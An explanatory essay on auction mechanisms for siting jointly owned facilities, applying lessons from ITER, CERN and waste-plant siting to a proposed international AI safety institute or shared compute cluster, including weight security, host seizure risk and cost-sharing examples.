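Knaster's rule relies on partners reporting their values honestly, so economists have looked for rules that work when each partner knows only its own value. The main result comes from *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987). The paper examines when partners can give a jointly owned asset to whoever values it most, with payments among themselves that sum to zero, and leave every partner expecting to do at least as well as if it had kept its share. One of its opening examples is a group of towns that need a hazardous-waste dump and must decide which should provide the site.

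Their answer depends on who owns what at the start. With equal shares it is always possible. If a single partner owns everything, it is never possible, because the owner has a reason to overstate its value, buyers have a reason to understate theirs, and some worthwhile trades fail. In between, it depends on how widely the values might vary. If every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely, and *rᵢ* is partner *i*'s share, the condition is

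Σ *rᵢ*^(*n*/(*n*−1)) ≤ *n*/(*n*+1).

For six partners, this allows one of them to hold up to about 77% if the others split the rest equally.

In the bidding game that achieves this, each partner pays its own bid minus the average of the other bids, so a partner that bids high may have to pay even if it loses. Partners with large shares receive compensation before the bidding, because the game treats everyone alike. If the shares are equal, these payments are zero.

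Cramton and colleagues also tested simpler auctions in which only the winner pays and the others receive equal amounts. The price can be the highest bid, the second-highest bid or something in between. If A and B bid honestly and the second-highest bid sets the price, A pays each of the others 600 ÷ 6 = €100 million. B gets the same as the other losers, so all the money works like a host premium and none of it is a side payment. These auctions always work when shares are equal, but otherwise they work only if shares are nearly equal. For six partners with evenly spread values, they fail if anyone's share is above roughly 20%.

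The theory assumes that the value each partner places on the site is independent of the others', that all the values come from the same known distribution, and that everyone has enough cash and cares only about the average result. Most of these conditions don't hold in contests over research sites. Everyone at the ITER talks knew that Europe and Japan valued the reactor's site more than South Korea did. A site is also worth less to every bidder if the machine turns out to be expensive, so their values are correlated.

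The starting shares matter across these cases. Before anyone has prepared a site, states can plausibly treat their claims as equal, and a simple auction might work. By 1994, when CERN's members asked France and Switzerland to pay extra for the Large Hadron Collider, the two hosts already had the tunnel and were close to being sole owners. South Africa and Australia each strengthened their claims to the Square Kilometre Array by building telescopes during the contest. Partners who want an auction should therefore agree on it early.

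Even a perfect auction would find only the state that most wants to host, which may not have the best site for the science. The partners would still have to exclude unsuitable sites first, as ITER's inspectors tried to do.

### Auctions for facilities nobody wants

Most published proposals for siting auctions concern waste plants, where the host needs compensation instead of paying to host. *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities* (Minehart and Neeman, 2002) reviews the earlier ones. Howard Kunreuther and Paul Kleindorfer proposed that the lowest bidder should host the plant and receive its own bid, while the other bidders pay theirs. This collects more than the host receives, and returning the surplus would distort the bids. William Samuelson studied an auction between two communities in which the lower bidder hosts the plant and receives the higher bid.

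In Minehart and Neeman's own version, the lowest bidder hosts and the second-lowest bid sets the compensation, which the communities share in proportion to their waste. Suppose three towns produce equal amounts and bid €30 million, €50 million and €70 million. The first town hosts the plant and receives a third of €50 million from each of the other two, or €33.3 million in total, for a burden of €30 million. Payments always balance, and no town would do better by withdrawing and treating its own waste. The second-lowest bidder could still gain by understating its burden, but it would risk having to host the plant for too little money. Minehart and Neeman argue that this risk keeps bids close to the true burdens, particularly when there are many communities.

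*Choosing and sharing* (Laurent-Lucchetti and Leroux, 2011) proposes another mechanism, which selects the cheapest host but permits any division of the cost that leaves every participant willing to take part. This would suit partners who had already agreed on their contributions. *A mechanism for the efficient provision of Potential Pareto public goods* (Ferraz and Mantilla) uses the bids to set the facility's size as well as its location. The Square Kilometre Array's members settled its size only after choosing the sites.

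A blog post at Econlib (2003) describes a simpler idea from Herbert Inhaber. The government would raise its offer every week or month until some community accepted, and residents would start urging their leaders to bid before a neighbour took the money. The offers for ITER also rose, but no rule required the best one to win.

There is little evidence from trials. In *Experimental Evidence on the Multibidding Mechanism*, Pérez-Castrillo reports that a procedure for choosing a common project "performed quite well" in the laboratory, where participants kept their valuations private. Unlike governments, however, these participants did not have to defend the result to voters.

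A Massachusetts law that relied on incentives to persuade communities to accept hazardous-waste plants had less encouraging results. Developers tried to site six plants between 1981 and 1990. All six attempts failed, according to Minehart and Neeman, and one company wrote off $16 million on a $42 million incinerator. Developers picked the site before negotiating with the town, so this was not a test of auctions. But a survey of several Massachusetts towns found that safety inspections and groundwater protection reduced opposition more reliably than cash did. People who fear a facility may not regard money as the right kind of compensation.

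### What a single price leaves out

In the worked example, A knows that hosting is worth €900 million, but a real host learns the cost of its obligations over decades. Suppose A expects €1.5 billion of benefits and €600 million of costs that fall on the host alone. If those costs double, the site is worth only €300 million, and A has paid €642 million for it. The highest bidder is also likely to be the one that has most underestimated these costs. OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023) recommends that partners share one risk assessment and plan for overruns in the budget. Partners could also agree to split the host's extra costs by formula, which would make bids safer but give the host less reason to control spending.

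Knaster's procedure also assumes that everyone stays. If B could earn €300 million by leaving and building a smaller machine, €208 million would not keep it in. A could add the missing €92 million and still come out €167 million ahead, so a deal is possible, but the price would then depend on what B could earn by leaving rather than on its share of the claim. By contrast, Europe's plan to build ITER without Japan reduced what Japan could expect from holding out.

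A government also bids on behalf of many people who disagree. Over ITER, the Japanese government, Aomori prefecture and Japan's scientists had different interests, and no single figure describes what the site was worth to all of them. Compensation may also go to people other than those who lose. One question raised on Econlib is whether a public employee who rents a home would be more eager than others to bid for a waste site if the money went to the local government. In a research contest, a payment to the national science budget does little for the region that had prepared a site.

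The last omission is the form of payment. Legislatures that will vote for joint research may refuse to send another country money for giving up a bid. Suppose A has to deliver the €100 million side payment as research projects in B's country, and B values them at half their cost. A must then spend €200 million to satisfy B. But if A's own scientists get €100 million worth of research from the projects, A's net cost is €100 million, the same as a cash transfer. Paying in projects is wasteful only when A's scientists have little use for them.

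## Where to put a jointly funded AI safety institute or compute cluster

No governments have yet competed to host a joint AI safety institute or a publicly owned cluster large enough to train the most advanced models. An institute needs researchers who are willing to move to the host country and AI companies that will let it test their models. A cluster needs electricity, chips and a host that the other members trust not to take it over. Researchers can use a cluster remotely, so partners who want both can choose the sites separately.

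### The proposals so far

The most detailed plan is for a "CERN for AI", an idea that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has endorsed. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a single hub for researchers and one to five separate compute hubs. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for the same Brussels think tank, estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that host a hub could pay extra, for instance by financing their own infrastructure. Max Reddel, a co-author of both reports, told Swissinfo that the locations were still undecided.

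The EU has put its effort into AI gigafactories. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, board members of a confederation of European AI laboratories, complain in *The European Commission is playing with words* (Science Business) that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN for AI that researchers have wanted for nearly ten years.

In 2021, an American government commission recommended a multilateral AI research institute for allied countries, but the recommendation seems to have led to nothing. Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out a much larger partnership, which also remains a proposal. The United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together, starting with a pilot project and investing more if it worked. Other countries would join mainly to get access to advanced chips.

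National AI safety institutes already do some of the work that a joint one would do. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed three months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) says these institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but have no regulatory powers. An international network links them with similar bodies in other countries, including Canada and Singapore. Each government pays for its own institute at home, so the network never had to choose a site, and it doesn't appear to have led to a joint laboratory.

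Only China's proposal named a host city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in that city. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Neither agency reported what members will pay or how they will vote.

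By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training in developing countries. Russia has also accepted the agreement, which takes effect on 26 November 2026 according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, though that may only be the date of the Russian decree. At the members' first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If other members agree with him, WAICO may have to choose a site for a computing cluster as well as an office.

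China avoided a siting contest by offering Shanghai from the start. But The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. China's ambassador in Washington has since invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, and Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* relays a report that China has invited the EU too. These countries would probably hesitate to join any AI organisation that China led, so the Shanghai headquarters may not be what keeps them away. Still, when a country names itself host, it limits membership to countries that can accept that choice.

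### An institute needs people and permission

A safety institute costs very little compared with a reactor. By late 2024 Britain had set aside £100 million for its institute until 2030, and the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. A joint institute employing 300 people at €250,000 each would need €75 million a year, or €12.5 million from each of six members. Governments might still compete for the prestige, but they would have little reason to fight for years over 300 jobs.

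Recruitment would be harder than finding the money. According to Juijn and colleagues, Google DeepMind and similar companies have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. No public institute will match that, but the host can help by exempting salaries from income tax, as Japan did for European staff on the joint fusion projects. At a tax rate of 40%, a tax-free salary of €150,000 is worth as much as a taxed salary of €250,000. All staff should get the exemption and be paid on the same scale, because JET's use of two pay scales led to litigation.

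Petropoulos and colleagues credit Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, with getting through bureaucracy quickly, while the EU's AI Office has struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff. The difference may have as much to do with hiring rules as with the number of AI researchers in London, and partners could copy Britain's hiring rules anywhere. The British institute could also lend staff to a new facility in London, but the facility might draw staff away from the institute if it paid better, as ITER did to the French laboratory at Cadarache.

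A host can in effect veto an appointment by refusing a visa. This matters more in AI than in fusion, because governments are more likely to suspect an AI researcher from a rival country of spying. The partners could require the host to decide on visas within a month and to explain any refusal to the institute's council. A second office in another country would let the institute employ people the host won't admit.

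The institute would not have to be near the AI companies, because its staff could run many tests over the internet. But they would need the companies' permission to test a model before its release or to study its inner workings. Most leading developers are American, so the US government has the most influence over them, while the EU can set conditions for selling in its market. The institute could benefit from both powers wherever it was, if the United States and the EU joined and shared the access they obtained, so its membership matters more than its location for gaining access.

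Araujo and colleagues report that critics already worry that the national institutes' close relationship with industry could affect their impartiality. A joint institute in San Francisco or London would also test products made by its host country's companies. To protect its independence, its members could agree to publish every result unless two-thirds objected, fix the budget several years ahead and limit any one member's share of it to a quarter. The host could still put pressure on staff who live there. But an institute that has lost its independence can move to another city within months, since its main assets are its staff and their knowledge.

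### What the host of a cluster controls

A cluster is much harder to move, and its host has power over it that no voting rule can remove.

A host first needs to offer enough electricity. A €5 billion cluster would probably need roughly 150 megawatts for computing, the minimum the EU set for its larger gigafactories at a similar cost. Quite a few regions could provide that, given time. In 2024 Belfield thought that the largest training runs might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much as the biggest nuclear plants produce. Very few countries could offer that at a single site, so a more ambitious project would have fewer possible hosts and less bargaining power over them.

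Most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, and the US government restricts their export, so it can influence where a cluster is built even if it doesn't join the project. A cluster in Shanghai would probably have to rely mostly on Chinese chips. Partners should get export licences before they choose a site. They also need some assurance that they can import replacement chips, because a refusal in the fifth year would leave an expensive facility with old processors. Belfield proposes going further and barring countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. This could work because many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies.

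The most valuable thing in the cluster may be a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on other hardware. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Theft is less of a concern at ITER, because nobody can carry off a fusion reactor and the members have to license their inventions to one another.

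RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Protection against a capable foreign state requires the fourth or fifth level, and a developer may need help from its own country's intelligence agencies to reach them. This is a serious problem for a joint cluster, because the agency protecting the weights would belong to the host. It would know the defences better than anyone and could copy the weights without the other members finding out.

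The host could also send police into the building or order the grid operator to cut the power. A treaty can make the site immune from search and seizure, which gives the other members a legal claim and makes a takeover more embarrassing, but it won't keep soldiers out. The members would get more practical protection by storing encrypted copies of the weights in another country and splitting the key so that, for example, any four of the six members could unlock them together. They would then still have the model if the host seized the chips. A determined host might still extract the weights from the chips while the model was running. Some chips have secure areas that make this harder, but partners shouldn't rely on these areas because the host would have unlimited time alone with the hardware.

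However, a host would gain less from seizing the cluster than it seems. The chips would soon be obsolete, and the host might be unable to replace them if one of the members it took them from controls chip exports. Secretly copying the model weights has neither drawback, so partners should worry more about copying than about seizure.

### A €5 billion cluster with six members

Suppose six countries pay €5 billion for a cluster of 80,000 processors, including the building and five years of running costs. Countries A and B both want to host it, and A wins. Valued at cost, each 1% of the computing time is worth €50 million. In the table, A's payment for the site is its contribution minus the value of the computing time it receives.

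| | Equal shares | Host pays 40%, equal time | Host pays 40%, B compensated | Host pays 40%, time follows money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | €833m | €2,000m | €2,000m | €2,000m |
| A's computing time | 16.7% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 40% |
| B pays | €833m | €600m | €600m | €600m |
| B's computing time | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.7% | 12% |
| Each of the other four pays | €833m | €600m | €600m | €600m |
| Their computing time, each | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 12% |
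| What A pays for the site | €0 | €1,167m | €1,367m | €0 |

With equal shares, B gets nothing for giving up its bid. If A pays 40% and everyone still gets the same computing time, each of the others saves €233 million, but B gains no more than the four countries that never wanted the site.

A can compensate B with four percentage points of its own computing time, worth €200 million at cost. B could use this time to run 3,200 processors all year or the whole cluster for about 15 days a year. If B wants to train a large model, it should ask for the 15 days.

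B should also ask for its time early, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose an hour is worth its cost in the first year and 30% less each year after that. Four percentage points for five years would then be worth €111 million. Eight points for the first two and a half years would give B the same number of hours, but they would be worth €156 million. The extra €45 million comes from A, which gives up more valuable hours, so the schedule deserves as much attention as the percentage.

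Computing time suits B better than contracts like the ones Japan received over ITER, because its researchers get the full value of every hour.

A host share of 40% looks too high if all partners get equal computing time. Under the sealed-bid procedure, A would have to value hosting at €1.9 billion and B at €1.2 billion to produce these payments. Those values are hard to believe for a data centre that employs few people and buys most of its equipment abroad. A 40% share is reasonable if A also gets 40% of the computing time, as at LUMI, but then A pays nothing for the site and B gets no compensation.

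As a compromise, A might pay 25% of the cost and take 20% of the time, while each of the others pays 15% and takes 16%. A would in effect pay €250 million for the site, and each of the others would gain €50 million. If A gave B two percentage points of its time, B's gain would rise to €150 million and A would pay €350 million for the site.

### Which terms carry over

ITER's partners could reasonably give the site to the highest bidder, but a very high bid to host a cluster should make the other partners suspicious. A partner that offers €2 billion for equal computing time may want the option of taking over the hardware or copying the model weights, since jobs, contracts and prestige don't explain such a large bid. The auctions that economists have designed would give the site to this bidder. Partners should therefore agree on security and inspection first, then see who still wants to host.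 The problem hardly arises for an institute, because there is much less to take.

A second centre would compensate B and make the partners safer. If they put 60,000 processors in A and 20,000 in B, with a copy of the weights in each, neither host could shut down the whole project. But the largest training run could use only 60,000 processors, unless engineers get better at training one model across distant sites. Belfield acknowledges that such advances would weaken the case for a huge joint facility. With them, partners would also lose much less by splitting one. An institute can have two offices at little extra cost, though small teams often work better together.

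Caps on overruns should work better for a cluster than they did for ITER, because a smaller cluster is still usable, while a partly built reactor can't run. Suppose the building costs €500 million more than planned and each processor, with its networking, costs €40,000. The partners could stay within budget by buying 67,500 processors, 12,500 fewer than planned. An institute that overspends could likewise hire fewer people. But if the other members accepted a smaller cluster to cover the overrun, A would have little reason to control the cost of the building. A should therefore pay for overruns on the building, and all six members should share any increase in chip prices. Because the chips are standard products, the other members are less likely than ITER's partners were to cause expensive changes to the building.

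Limits on the host's votes help only if the host obeys the council. If votes were proportional to contributions, A would have 40% and could block any decision that needed two-thirds. The partners could cap A's share of the votes at a third, as ITER's members did with Euratom during construction. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that strategic decisions should require a large majority of all full members and a large majority of the founders. Such rules would be useful for deciding who gets the whole cluster for a month or which safety tests a model must pass. They are even more valuable at an institute, where most of the power lies in choosing what to test and publish.

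ITER's host is not allowed to withdraw, and the reactor will stay where it is. A cluster's members could instead let the hosting agreement expire when the processors need replacing. They could then invite new bids, as ECMWF did when its computers outgrew its site in Reading. B would then give up hosting for one term rather than permanently, and might accept less compensation.

The agreement also has to cover a host that breaks its promises. Petropoulos and colleagues want clear rules for suspending or expelling members, for example after an unauthorised transfer of technology. Such rules would work against most members, but an expelled host would still have the chips. If A took over the cluster after two years, the processors would have three-fifths of their life left and would be worth about €1.9 billion, down from €3.2 billion. The other members would have paid 60% of the bill, so A would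 owe them about €1.15 billion. They could collect at least part of it if A had placed a deposit in a third country when construction began.

### What eighteen months would cost

ITER's partners spent 18 months deadlocked over two sites. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both report that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an 18-month deadlock would span between four and five doublings, so AI systems that could do a day's work at the start could do tasks about 20 times longer, or about a month's work, by the end.

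The trend may slow, and the length of the tasks a system can complete is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. But even if the doubling time were eight months, those tasks would become almost five times longer in 18 months. Plasma physics did not change while Europe and Japan argued over ITER's site, but a safety institute that spent that long negotiating its own site could find that its planned tests were for models nobody used any more.

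Partners can avoid some of this by starting work before they agree on the site. National institutes could lend staff to a joint team that rents offices and computing time. Every bidder would know that temporary offices tend to become permanent, so the team should work in a country that isn't bidding. The partners could also agree at the start to draw lots between the acceptable sites if they haven't decided within six months. A lottery would have been hard to accept for a reactor worth billions to its host, but it is a reasonable way to choose between two good cities for an institute.

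For a cluster, the partners should not order processors until they have a site. Processors bought for €3.2 billion and used for five years lose about €53 million of value a month, so leaving them in a warehouse for 18 months would waste almost €1 billion. If the partners wait to order, they lose research time rather than money, and they can buy newer chips with the same budget.

### Is the comparison with ITER and CERN fair?

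Chatham House reports that some people want an institution like CERN for AI safety because CERN let countries do work that none could have done alone. The most obvious objection is that private companies already lead in AI, whereas no company was building anything like ITER or the Large Hadron Collider when governments planned them. According to Juijn and colleagues, the EU's shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, while Microsoft reportedly wanted 1.8 million by the end of that year. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, about three times what a CERN for AI would spend on data centres in three years.

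Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, and that research on making AI trustworthy could influence the whole field. Their reply is more convincing for a safety institute than for a project to build leading models. Testing a model or looking for ways to control it can take a small fraction of the computing used to train it. Researchers still need access to AI companies' best models, so an institute would depend on those companies however much its members spent.

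Pooled computing could also speed up the dangerous capabilities that a safety project is meant to guard against. The CERN for AI proposal includes turning promising research into cutting-edge systems. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer, more secure and less prone to misuse than separate projects by companies or rival states. This is plausible if the joint project replaces the others. But his plan brings in the remaining projects only after the pilot and the larger investments that follow it, so for several years the joint project would be one more competitor. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the institution set capability thresholds in advance and tighten security and oversight whenever a model crosses one. That would help if members kept to the thresholds when a rival was ahead.

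Partners could instead restrict the cluster to safety research. The same processors can train a dangerous model as easily as test one, so enforcing the restriction would require inspectors who could see what was running. Inspectors from several countries would be easier to place in a joint cluster than in a private one, which is a decent argument for building a joint one.

Rivals may also refuse to trust any host. China, Russia and the United States all joined ITER in France, but none of them expected a quick military advantage from a fusion experiment, whereas they might expect one from an advanced AI model. A neutral host such as Switzerland would ease this distrust, but it would still need imported chips, and a small country might find it harder to keep larger ones from stealing a model's weights.

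A joint cluster therefore looks realistic only for countries that already trust one another with secrets. Rivals could still cooperate on safety without hosting each other's computers, by testing models at home and exchanging methods and some results. China and the United States could start with the dialogue on AI they announced in September 2026.
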